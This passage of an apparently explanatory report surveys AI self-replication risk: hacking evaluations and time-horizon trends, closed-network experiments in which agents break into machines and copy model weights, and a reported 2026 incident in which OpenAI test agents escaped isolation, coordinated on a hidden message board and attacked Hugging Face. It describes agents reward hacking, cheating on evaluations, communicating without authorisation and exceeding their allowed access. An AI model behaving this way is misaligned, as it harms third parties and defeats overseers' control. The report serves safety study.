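GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at every difficulty level except the top one, Elite, where neither model solved anything. However, GPT-5.6 Sol did no worse on hard challenges than on easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra solved more of the hard challenges than the medium ones. How hard a challenge is for people is evidently only a rough guide to how hard it is for these models, so their failure to solve any Elite challenges is less reassuring than it sounds.

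Irregular also has a set of 22 narrower challenges in three areas, including evasion, which few component tests cover at all. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 at least once. Counting a single success as a solve is a generous standard. It is fair for an attacker who can keep trying, but misleading for an agent trying to stay hidden, because a defender would remove that agent after its first mistake.

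High scores also need checking because an agent may have cheated. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An agent that gets credit through a shortcut has not necessarily shown the skill the test was meant to measure.

### Measuring progress by task length

Success rates on a fixed set of tasks stop being useful once models pass nearly everything. They are also hard to interpret, because a model that passes 70 percent of an easy set could be less capable than one that passes 20 percent of a difficult set. Evaluators therefore also measure the length of task a model can complete. METR developed this method, and AISI adapted it to hacking. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, explains the calculation.

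Each task's length is the time a human expert would need to complete it. The institute timed experts on more than a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It then runs a model on all the tasks and uses the success rates to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the task length at which it would succeed 80 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes. The time horizon doesn't measure how long the model itself takes, and it applies only to tasks like those in the set.

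To describe progress, the institute fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each date:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d),

where H₀ is the horizon at the start, t is the time since then in months, and d is the doubling time. In November 2025 the institute estimated d at 8 months. In February 2026 it put the figure at 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. The difference is larger than it looks. With a doubling time of 8 months the horizon grows 2.8-fold in a year, and with 4.7 months it grows almost sixfold.

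Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which the institute tested in the spring of 2026, then did substantially better than either trend predicted. The institute could not tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. It also couldn't measure the two models properly, because its tasks were too easy for them. Only six tasks in the set take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes about 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time and GPT-5.5 completed five every time, so their estimated horizons have a very wide upper margin of error.

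Even this understates what the models can do. The institute limits how much text a model may process on each task so that results stay comparable from year to year. Without the limit, models succeed too often for the institute to calculate a horizon. AISI reported in mid-2026 that raising such limits also changes how fast the most advanced models appear to be improving, so the doubling time of 4.7 months depends on how the models were tested.

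The direction of the trend is much more certain than its exact rate. When AISI left out one model at a time, its estimate of the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's results for software tasks imply a doubling time of 4.2 months over the same period. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that a separate group, Lyptus Research, tested hacking with the help of ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, compared with 9.8 months since 2019. Lyptus put the horizon of the best models it tested at about three hours. That figure isn't comparable with AISI's because it is for a 50 percent success rate, a much easier standard than 80 percent.

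Time horizons fit some parts of the replication scenario better than others. Breaking into a server has a definite end, so evaluators can time an expert doing it. But keeping a copy running for a month on a machine whose owner might notice has no natural human completion time, so a horizon of 12 or even 100 hours would not indicate how long a copy would last.

### Simulated company networks

A cyber range is a simulated computer network that an agent must work through, planning ahead and recovering from failures. Ranges are closer to a real attack than isolated challenges are, and until recently models were poor at them. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that, in one nine-stage range, models were getting better at the easiest of the first three stages but rarely completed the second or third.

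AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, found continued improvement on isolated challenges and significant improvement on multi-step simulations. In one of these simulations, "The Last Ones", the agent has to attack a company network of about 20 machines, and no model had completed it before Mythos Preview did. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. A newer version of Mythos Preview then became the first model to complete AISI's other simulation at the time, "Cooling Tower".

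In December the institute published results for a harder range. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no planted route for the agent to find.

| Range | Model | Runs that completed it |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
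| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The middling results are imprecise because there were so few runs. At the 95 percent confidence level, three successes in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate between about 7 and 65 percent, and six in ten with a rate between about 26 and 88 percent. These ranges overlap so much that the results for The Last Ones don't establish that Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5. Twelve successes in 12 runs are more informative, because they make a true rate below about 74 percent implausible.

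The institute spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and expected it to last. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in the headline refer to the fastest run. Both models also formed hypotheses about the network, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before. The institute said the results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical", its highest level of cyber capability.

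Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a misconfiguration gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute intended. They had no login credentials, but they were effectively attackers who already had a foothold. The Zero Energy results are therefore strong evidence that these models can move through a well-secured network, but weaker evidence that they can get into one from outside. The institute plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

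The models also ran without the cyber safeguards that OpenAI applies for the public, so the test is a poor guide to what an ordinary customer could do with GPT-6.2 Astra. Testing without safeguards is more useful for the replication scenario, because someone running stolen weights could also run them without OpenAI's filters, and evaluators of a rogue model want to know what it could do without restrictions.

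### Trends and early warning

Component tests are most useful when evaluators repeat them. A score of 40 percent on 70 hacking tasks means little by itself, because nobody knows what score corresponds to a successful attack on a real hospital. But if the tasks and the computing budget stay the same, a model that scores 80 percent a year later is almost certainly a better hacker, even if the tasks are somewhat unrealistic. Separate tests also show which skills have improved. In 2025, they showed that models were good at acquiring resources and bad at persisting, which a single score for the whole replication sequence could not have revealed.

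Forecasting from the trends has gone less well. Thesis9 notes that the institute repeatedly raised its forecasts during 2026 and saw no sign that the acceleration was slowing. In every published surprise in this series, models reached a level sooner than evaluators expected. A cautious reader should probably treat the fitted curves as closer to the slow end of what could happen than to the middle.

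The gap between closed and open-weight models is a rough measure of how much time the tests give governments and companies to prepare. In July 2026 AISI found that the leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that an open-weight model released in October matched a closed model from June on three new ranges with stronger security, although neither completed AISI's hardest range. AISI concluded that the gap was broadly unchanged.

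This gap matters more for self-replication than for most other risks, because an open-weight model would not need to steal its weights to copy itself. If the gap holds, an open-weight model able to solve Zero Energy could appear in the first half of 2027. This date is extrapolated from a handful of models, and the institute warned in July that its estimate could not predict whether open-weight developers would match the largest recent jumps. Even so, the tests are meant to provide this kind of warning. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded to the Zero Energy results the same month. Its post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) told organisations that progress in AI had changed their calculation of risk.

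A test is useful as a warning only while models still fail part of it. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* suggests that capture-the-flag challenges may be close to exhausted, and that ranges of passive, vulnerable machines may soon follow. One range took five months to build, and models solved it the first time it was used, so evaluators got the warning all at once. They would have learned more from a test that models solved gradually over a year.

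### Chaining, defenders and real services

Models that do well on separate tasks do not always do well on long sequences. GLM-5.2, for example, matched Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks but only the older Opus 4.5 on the ranges. In The Last Ones, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as the eleventh step and then stalled. AISI points out that a model may stall like this because it lacks the hacking skill for that particular step or because it cannot sustain a plan for so long. Only the second would be a general obstacle to replication, and the result on the range does not show which one applies.

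Zero Energy suggests that chaining hacking steps together is no longer much of a barrier for the leading closed models. The replication scenario requires a longer chain. A range ends when the agent reaches an objective inside the network, but an agent copying itself must then find a machine with suitable processors, install a large model there and keep it running. A model could therefore pass every range and still fail at the stages where RepliBench found models weakest.

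The absence of defenders is a bigger gap. AISI's earlier ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. Zero Energy had automated security controls, but no security team was watching or responding, so according to Thesis9, the test cannot show whether a model could avoid detection or keep its access on a live network. The results don't even show how conspicuous the models are when they try to be quiet, because an agent that loses nothing by setting off an alarm has no reason to avoid one. RAND argues that evaluators should add active defenders to their test environments, and AISI said in May that it was developing such tests.

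The tests also do not involve real services. The agents in the 2023 pilot often failed to create accounts for themselves, which is partly why the researchers supplied credentials. Zero Energy had no internet access, cloud systems or real users, and it was smaller than most company networks. Thesis9 observes that a small network offers fewer ways in but is also easier to navigate. RepliBench covers cloud purchases and identity checks, but in simplified form. Evaluators can hardly avoid this simplification, because testing whether a model can deceive a real bank would involve actual fraud.

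Real providers also change their checks, freeze suspicious accounts and ask customers difficult questions, sometimes weeks after a payment goes through. The UK AI Security Institute withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, so outsiders cannot judge how much of this behaviour the tests reproduce. Models have scored best at getting money and computing power, where success depends most on how a bank or cloud company behaves.

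## Experiments that run the whole sequence in closed networks

Component tests can't show whether an agent that can do each step can do all of them in a row. Since 2025, four research groups have tested this by having agents copy a model from machine to machine inside closed networks. In each experiment, some models completed the whole sequence. But none of the groups put a defender on the network. They also made different parts of the task easy, so headlines about a model "replicating itself" describe different achievements.

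### Copying without a break-in

The simplest experiment leaves out the hacking. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) at Fudan University in Shanghai asked each of 32 AI systems to set up a separate, running copy of itself on a computer it could already access, without telling it how. Each system had to log in to the target, install any missing software, copy its weights and its own program across, and start both. A trial succeeded only if the copied model and program ran on the target, answered queries, and could keep working if the original stopped.

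Eleven of the 32 systems managed this in at least some of their ten trials. Larger models did better, with the success rate rising from 10 percent for a model with 14 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) to 70 percent for one with 123 billion. With only ten trials, seven successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 40 to 89 percent. Still, a 14-billion-parameter model can run on a personal computer, so the ability was not confined to models that need a data centre.

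Pan and colleagues mainly chose open-weight models, because an agent that relies on a company's server hasn't really made an independent copy.

The result seemed to contradict the leading companies' findings. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested their own models on separate replication skills in 2024 and early 2025, and concluded that the risk was minimal because the models failed several key tasks. Yet the models that succeeded in Shanghai ranked well below OpenAI's o1 on public leaderboards. A poor harness can make a model look weak, and Pan and colleagues pointed out that the companies had published too little about their harnesses for anyone to reproduce the tests.

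The tasks were also probably not equally hard. The target in Shanghai was a container, a sealed software environment that behaves like a separate computer, and the whole test ran on a physical server that the researchers controlled. The agent also started with a working installation of itself, which it could examine before copying. A model could fail at buying computing power or setting up an unfamiliar system and still do well on this test. For the same reason, the experiment is weaker evidence of danger than the paper's title suggests. An ordinary worm could spread copies of a model without any intelligence. An AI agent becomes a new kind of problem only if it can also get into machines without their owners' permission.

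Pan and colleagues also tested harder variants, in which the targets had missing software, restricted network access or too little disk space, and some runs succeeded. They also report runs in which agents copied themselves without an explicit instruction, though this is evidence about propensity, and the behavior depends heavily on how the researchers framed the situation.

### Adding the break-in

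In a Palisade Research experiment published in May 2026, Air and colleagues explicitly instructed an agent on one machine to take over a second, which ran a vulnerable web application, and then set up a copy there. They tracked four milestones in the break-in, from finding the application to gaining full control of the machine, and four in the copying, from finding the model's files to getting an answer from the new copy. A run counted as a success only if the copy answered.

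The targets were deliberately weak. Each had a single low-difficulty flaw and no further layer of defence. The flaws belonged to four types that are regularly reported in real software, but they were easier to exploit than such flaws usually are on the internet.

Air and colleagues tested three releases each from Anthropic and OpenAI:

| Model | Released | Runs without a refusal | Working copies |
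|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 36 of 36 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 37 of 43 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 36 of 40 | 29 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 47 of 50 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 85 of 127 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 36 of 82 | 12 (33%) |

Success rates rose sharply between releases. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 came out three months apart, and the success rate went from 16 to 81 percent. The number of runs was small, but the true rate for Opus 4.6 is probably between 65 and 90 percent, which is still far above Opus 4.5's. OpenAI's models went from no successes in 85 runs, with GPT-5.1, to success in a third of runs four months later. GPT-5.1 may have been able to complete the sequence occasionally, but a high success rate is very unlikely. Someone who had tested only the November models could reasonably have expected the whole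 sequence to stay out of reach for longer than it did, since newer models were completing it by spring.

None of these commercial models copied itself. Their weights were on Anthropic's and OpenAI's servers, where the agents couldn't reach them, so the researchers put the files of an open-weight model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B, on the starting machine and had the agents copy those. Opus 4.6 installed this different, weaker model on a machine it had broken into, which does not count as replication under Pan and colleagues' definition. The installed model would have had to continue without Opus 4.6.

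Another reason Air and colleagues included the commercial models was to estimate how well open-weight models will do once they catch up. They probably have by now, since Opus 4.6 is ten months old and AISI put the lag in hacking skill at four to seven months. Today's best open-weight models might still not score 81 percent, because they would have to copy themselves, and a larger model is harder to move and run than the Qwen model was. But the 19 percent that Qwen3.5-122B itself achieved is probably not the best an open-weight model could do now.

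### What the refusals hide

All these percentages leave out runs in which the model refused the task, which for some models is most of them. Qwen3.5-122B refused 77 times out of 124, and GPT-5.4 refused 46 times out of 82. If the refusals counted as failures, GPT-5.4 would drop from 33 to 15 percent and Qwen3.5-122B from 19 to 7 percent. Opus 4.6, which refused only four times, would still be above 70 percent.

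Excluding refusals makes sense in a test of capability, and the evaluators in the 2023 pilot likewise edited them out. A refusal shows only how the model responded to one set of instructions, and the threat models that matter most here involve a person who has bypassed the model's refusals or a model that never refused in the first place. The higher figures, which exclude refusals, are the right ones for those cases, while the lower figures are closer to what would happen if somebody simply asked.

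Leaving out refused runs may also slightly bias the comparison between models. Air and colleagues tried 22 versions of the instructions, and a model may have refused some versions more often than others. The remaining runs would then not be a random sample, and their mix of instructions could differ between models. This can hardly matter for differences as large as the one between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, but it could matter for close comparisons, such as the tie at 33 percent between GPT-5.4 and the best of the Qwen models.

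### Where the runs failed

The open-weight models did copy themselves. Because Air and colleagues reported how often each of them gained full control of the target, it is possible to separate hacking from copying:

| Model | Runs without a refusal | Gained full control | Working copies | Copies as a share of break-ins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 of 124 | 64% | 9 (19%) | 30% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 25 of 26 | 36% | 0 | 0% |
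| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 of 31 | 81% | 4 (13%) | 16% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 of 59 | 58% | 16 (33%) | 57% |

Take Qwen3.5-122B. Of its 47 runs, 64 percent, or about 30, gained full control of the target. About 12 of those 30 went on to find the model's files, and 9 of the 12 ended with a copy that answered. Each stage depends on the one before, so the overall rate is the product of the conditional rates:

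30/47 × 12/30 × 9/12 = 0.64 × 0.40 × 0.75 ≈ 0.19.

More attempts failed right after the break-in than at any other stage. Of the 30 that broke in, 18 got no further with the copying. A hacking test alone would have scored this model at 64 percent, more than three times its success rate for the whole sequence.

A hacking test would also have ranked the models in the wrong order. Qwen3.6-35B was the best of the four at taking over the target but only third best at completing the whole sequence. Qwen3.6-27B, the smallest, broke in less often than two of the others but produced the most copies. The intervals around the completion rates are wide (about 10 to 33 percent for Qwen3.5-122B and 22 to 48 percent for Qwen3.6-27B), so the exact ranking is uncertain. But Air and colleagues report a similar pattern across all ten models, which mostly broke in at high rates and differed much more in whether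 they could copy a model afterwards.

This fits the 2025 RepliBench results, in which models were weaker at installing and maintaining copies than at the early steps. It also suggests that this weakness was fading by early 2026, at least for installation on a cooperative machine. The experiment did not test persistence, because each run ended as soon as the copy answered.

The commercial and open-weight results are not directly comparable because the two groups of agents used different harnesses and the open-weight agents were moving the model they were running on.

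### One copy after another

A self-copying model is a worm only if its copies can also attack other machines and copy themselves there. Air and colleagues tested this in two ways.

Working in containers, the researchers saved the state of a target after Qwen3.5-122B had copied itself there, then used that saved state as the attacker against a new target with a different flaw. The success rate fell from 19 percent at the first machine to 9 percent at the second and 6 percent at the third. The decline may have more to do with the targets than with any deterioration in the copies, since the copies had the same weights as the original and almost all of them found the next vulnerable application.

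These rates apply only after the previous copy has succeeded. The chance that one launch would get through all three machines, with one try at each, is therefore about

0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06 ≈ 0.001,

or one in a thousand. A worm isn't limited to one try, of course. At a success rate of 9 percent, a copy would need to attack about 11 machines of this kind, once each, to produce one successor on average. At 6 percent it would need about 17. On a network full of easy targets with suitable processors and nobody watching, that isn't many. On most real networks there may not be 11 such machines to find.

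The other test was a demonstration on ordinary rented machines, without containers. The researchers launched Qwen3.6-27B once on a machine in Canada. It broke into a machine in the United States and started a copy there. That copy did the same to a machine in Finland, and the copy in Finland did the same to one in India. Each target had a different flaw, and no person intervened. The three hops took 2 hours and 41 minutes. The last copy was working and could have gone on to another target when the researchers stopped the experiment.

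This is good evidence that such a chain is possible, and that the earlier results did not depend on running everything in containers on one server. It does not show how often a chain would succeed. If each hop worked a third of the time, as the first one did for this model in the container tests, three in a row would work about one time in 27. The agents also did not have to look for victims, because the researchers had set up each machine to lead to the next target and each target had a processor large enough for the model. The demonstration therefore skipped what Air and colleagues consider the probable main bottleneck.

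### A week on a simulated company network

The following month, researchers from the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute, Cambridge and ServiceNow published a test that did require searching. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm around an open-weight model small enough to run on a single graphics processor. In each of 15 runs, they released the worm on an isolated network of 33 simulated machines, a mixture of Linux servers, Windows computers and small connected devices, and left it alone for seven days.

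On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 vulnerabilities in each run, took over 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4. The results varied by three or four machines from run to run. Copies made further copies, for about five generations on average and seven at most.

The paper's percentages for these numbers are confusing. Guan and colleagues write that the worm exploited 73.8 percent of the network and replicated to 61.8 percent of it. The replication figure is right, since 20.4 is 61.8 percent of 33. But 23.1 machines out of 33 would be 70 percent. The 73.8 percent matches 23.1 divided by 31.3, the number of vulnerabilities found. The counts are safer to use, and using them doesn't change the conclusion.

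This worm copied itself to 88 percent of the machines it took over (20.4 copies from 23.1 takeovers). The equivalent figure for Qwen3.5-122B in Palisade's experiment was 30 percent. Much of the difference comes from what each group counted as a copy. Palisade required the full model to run on the target. Guan and colleagues' worm installed the model only on machines with a graphics processor. On the rest it installed just the agent program, which sent its queries to a machine that had the model. This let the worm spread to cheap devices that could never run a language model, and it made each copy much easier to produce.

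It also gave the worm a weakness that a fully self-contained copy wouldn't have. Guan and colleagues stress that no single machine controls the worm, because every infected computer with a graphics processor becomes a separate source of reasoning. But the copies on small devices can't do much without one of those computers, so defenders could largely disable the worm by finding and cleaning the few powerful machines.

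The experiment's most convincing result is the worm's adaptability. The worm worked out an approach for each machine, and it used published security advisories to exploit three vulnerabilities disclosed after its model's training data ended. A patch for the flaw behind WannaCry was available for months before the attack, but organisations still hadn't installed it. If a worm can act on an advisory within days, organisations have much less time to patch.

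WannaCry spread faster, though. It encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days, while Guan and colleagues' worm reached about 20 machines in a week. The experiment's network had only 33 machines, so the total would have been small no matter how fast the worm spread. But reasoning about each target takes time, and a slow worm gives defenders longer to notice it.

Nobody was watching for the worm, and the researchers deliberately left out anything that would have helped it hide. They didn't design it or tell it to cover its tracks or limit its network traffic, and they gave it no tools for doing so. They made this choice for safety, because concealment wasn't needed to show that the threat was credible and would have made the code more useful to criminals. They also built in features to contain the spread, sought guidance from the university and told the Canadian government about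 the results before publishing.

For the same reason, they have withheld much of the harness and are setting up a process for vetted researchers to apply to see it. That seems the right decision, but it limits what other people can conclude. Guan and colleagues argue that earlier evaluations underrated small models, and the worm's performance supports that claim. But that performance also owed a lot to the people who built the software around the model. The result is therefore stronger evidence about what a skilled group could release on purpose than about what a small model would manage on its own.

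### Cheap devices instead of data centres

All three experiments used machines that could run a model reasonably fast, or networks that contained some. The scarcity of such machines is one of the main reasons to doubt that copies could spread widely. In October 2026, two researchers at Anthropic questioned how much protection this scarcity offers. Their paper, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), looked at smart ovens, television boxes and other household devices, which are often badly secured and exist in enormous numbers.

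They ran three separate experiments, and news reports have sometimes blurred them together.

One experiment tested whether such hardware can run a useful model. The researchers bought 15 Android television boxes for about $55 each and split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across them, since no single box had enough memory. The model ran at 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. At that speed, a 1,000-token reply takes 43 minutes, and an agent that had to write 100,000 tokens during an attack would need about three days. People set up the boxes, so the experiment involved no replication.

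Another experiment tested whether a small model could get a model running on unfamiliar hardware. A 9-billion-parameter model succeeded on 8 of the 9 types of hardware the researchers tried. The experiment tested only one part of the sequence, and the model installed a different model rather than a copy of itself.

Zhou and Freeman ran the whole sequence in a closed network of eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. They planted an AI worm on one machine, and it had to find the others, get into them, copy files across, start a model there and launch the next generation. GLM-5.2, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site.

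The third experiment was heavily simplified. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) noted that the researchers had removed some security steps. The devices had an entrance that required no login, so the agents did not have to break in. Zhou and Freeman therefore call the result an upper bound on how often this would work in reality. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) explains that the imitation devices were also too small to run GLM-5.2, which directed the whole process from a separate server. The worm left a much smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, on each device.

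GLM-5.2 directed the spread, but the model being copied was a different one, so turning off the server running GLM-5.2 would have stopped the worm. Zhou and Freeman warn that a replicator of this kind would be hard to shut down because it has no central point. That would apply to the worm they foresee, but not to the one they tested. The model that ran on the television boxes didn't try to spread. The warning depends on combining abilities that the researchers showed separately, in different models. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026), which describes a model with 1 billion parameters turning on a nonexistent garage light when run on a home computer with 4 gigabytes of memory, quotes the researchers' own acknowledgment that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

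### The forecast for small models

Zhou and Freeman report that "GLM-5.2 and stronger models" completed the sequence in their simplified tests. GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model they tested that completed it. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them.

The two researchers gave a rough estimate that, if small models keep improving at their recent rate, they will match GLM-5.2 on this task by the end of 2026, and that small models that replicate by copying their own weights may be possible soon after. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of this forecast.

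Small models can already complete a replication sequence on powerful machines. In Palisade's test in May, a 27-billion-parameter model broke into a server and copied itself there in 16 of 48 runs, and Guan and colleagues' worm also used a small model. Both models ran on graphics processors. These results don't settle Zhou and Freeman's question, because the forecast concerns cheap devices with unfamiliar hardware, where starting a model is harder, and a sequence of up to eight machines.

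If a small model passes the test on time, it will have matched GLM-5.2 on devices that require no password. It would still need to run on the devices it infects, and 15 television boxes produce less than one token every two seconds. Zhou and Freeman accept that such a worm would spread slowly, taking days to double the number of infected devices.

华尔街见闻 reports a calculation based on Kimwolf, a botnet (a network of hijacked devices) that infected more than two million machines at its peak, many of them cheap television boxes. If an AI worm took over the same number and used 15 for each copy, about 133,000 copies could run at once. Their combined output would roughly equal that of 40 H100s, the data-centre chips that Palisade used for its largest model. Palisade needed two H100s, so two million hijacked devices would match the output of about 20 such setups.

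This supports Richard Ngo's argument that copies at the fringes of the internet would have too little computing power to compete with AI companies. It is much weaker evidence against the worry that nobody could remove them all. Zhou and Freeman suggest ways to make removal unnecessary. Internet providers could spot the gigabytes of data needed to move a model, since a television box doesn't normally send that much. Manufacturers could stop shipping devices with weak default passwords, as British law already requires. Neither measure has to work every time, as long as each copy produces fewer than one successor on average.

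### Objections and replies

The Anthropic study drew the sharpest criticism. Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux distribution and head of the software company CIQ, objected that the researchers had launched the AI programs with their own software, instructed them to spread, and left the target machines open. He called the experiment "engineered to succeed" and said it had still failed to demonstrate its headline claim (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). According to The Dispute Index, the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Brandon Vigliarolo of *The Register* made similar points.

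Zhou and Freeman had already disclosed most of these facts in their post, including the open entrance and the separate server, and had concluded that their success rate was an upper bound. To the charge that small models can't yet do this, they reply that they never claimed otherwise. The dispute is about whether the experiments justify saying "months away". Kurtzer is right that there was almost no hacking, and by Pan and colleagues' definition there was no self-replication either. But telling the model what to do isn't a flaw in a capability test. The forecast is based on how well models of different sizes can carry out the steps in sequence, and the open entrance doesn't invalidate that comparison, because all the models used it.

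The forecast's weakness is that it assumes small models will keep improving at the same rate on one simplified task, and then extrapolates from that task to millions of real devices. Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, read the post more sympathetically, as a reminder to watch for capability thresholds, which is perhaps the fairest way to use it. The television boxes won't be a danger this winter, but repeating the test on each new generation of small models would help show when they might become one.

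Critics of the Palisade study made a narrower complaint, that its targets were weak. Jamieson O'Reilly, who had compared them to soft jelly, added that this didn't reduce the value of the research. The paper doesn't really conflict with his complaint, or with the view of experts in Live Science that criminals are the nearer danger, because Air and colleagues describe their targets as easy and undefended and also consider deliberate release. The use of rented machines on three continents showed that the chain didn't need a laboratory's containers, but it didn't resolve O'Reilly's complaint, because those machines were just as poorly defended.

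### What each experiment left out

The four designs left out different things:

| | Pan and colleagues | Air and colleagues | Guan and colleagues | Zhou and Freeman (eight-machine test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What ran on the new machine | The agent's own model and program | Open-weight agents: their own model. Commercial agents: a Qwen model | The agent program everywhere, the model only where there was a graphics processor | A smaller model, directed from a separate server |
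| Hardened targets | No; the agent already had access | No; one easy flaw each and no further defences | No; common real-world flaws planted on the network | No; entry required no login |
| Active defenders | None | None | None | None |
| Stealth | Not measured | Not measured | Left out on purpose | Not measured |
| Unprompted motive | Not in the main test; some side trials had no explicit instruction | No; told to break in and copy | No; built to spread | No; told to spread |
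| Longest spread | One copy | Three machines in a row | Seven generations in seven days | All eight machines |

The best figures in each column come from different systems and don't describe a single worm. Opus 4.6's 81 percent came from a large commercial model that wasn't copying itself. The figure of 20.4 machines came from a harness that skilled people had built, which avoided most of the difficulty of running a model on weak hardware because weak machines didn't have to run one. The eight devices GLM-5.2 reached were unprotected.

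None of the four experiments included defenders, so the row on stealth is as hard to interpret as the results from AISI's ranges. Defenders would remove some of the copies in all four experiments, and probably a great many of Guan and colleagues' copies, since that worm made no effort to hide. An agent that tried to hide would lose fewer, but none of the four groups measured how many fewer. That figure would be the most useful one for judging whether copies could survive in the real world.

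The missing motive is a gap in the experiments only for the scenario in which a model goes rogue. For that scenario, the experiments skip the most doubtful step, the model's decision to leave. If the model is commercial, they also skip the theft of its weights.

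## Incidents and assessments inside AI companies

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute each found that agents they were testing had attacked real organisations or people. Nobody had told the agents to attack those targets. The incidents therefore had some features that the closed-network experiments lacked, including real defenders and a model deciding for itself what to do. But none of the three organisations has described a model copying its own weights.

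### The Hugging Face break-in

In early July, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent has to exploit a particular software flaw and capture a flag as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks and intended each one to work alone, without internet access.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with the AI safety group Redwood Research, reports that about 95 percent of the agents involved in the incident ran on an internal research model. OpenAI had trained this model for persistence and teamwork and never intended to release it. The other 5 percent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public. Both models lacked the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests, because OpenAI wanted to measure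 their full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, they also lacked the standing instructions and the automatic review of risky actions that its products have.

Roughly 1,200 agents found an improvised message board on OpenAI's systems and used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. They got onto the internet through a previously unknown flaw, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Between July 11 and July 13 they ran code on 41 of the company's production workers, which process datasets for its users. They gained full control of at least one machine and administrator-level access to a group of connected machines. They also took production credentials, a limited amount of internal data and four private code repositories. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. OpenAI (2026)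 added in an update to its first announcement that the agents had used accounts on four other services.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, shut the agents out on July 13 and disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer checking whether its own data was safe. On July 19, a security alert pointed OpenAI to unusual activity on its research systems, and on July 20 its staff connected that activity with the break-in. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and the public on July 21.

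OpenAI had failed to act on several earlier warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission. An alert on June 27 led responders to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later, heavy agent activity knocked out an internal service, and investigators discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service and restarted its hacking tests on July 7. The leaders handling that response did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating. These events closely resemble the kind of accident Carlucci and colleagues warned about, in which an alarm works but the organisation around it fails. OpenAI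 has since begun changing its rules, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports.

### Why the agents did it

The agents were trying to pass the test. In OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company names four patterns of behaviour that contributed:

- reward hacking, which means earning a good score in a way the test's designers did not intend;
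- persistence on tasks that seemed impossible;
- unauthorised communication between agents;
- agents adopting goals from one another.

Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93 percent were ones that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. Such tasks make up only 22 percent of the test (198 of 898), and ExploitGym's creators think that some of them cannot be solved in the intended way at all. Agents were more likely to join the board when OpenAI allowed them to reason for longer.

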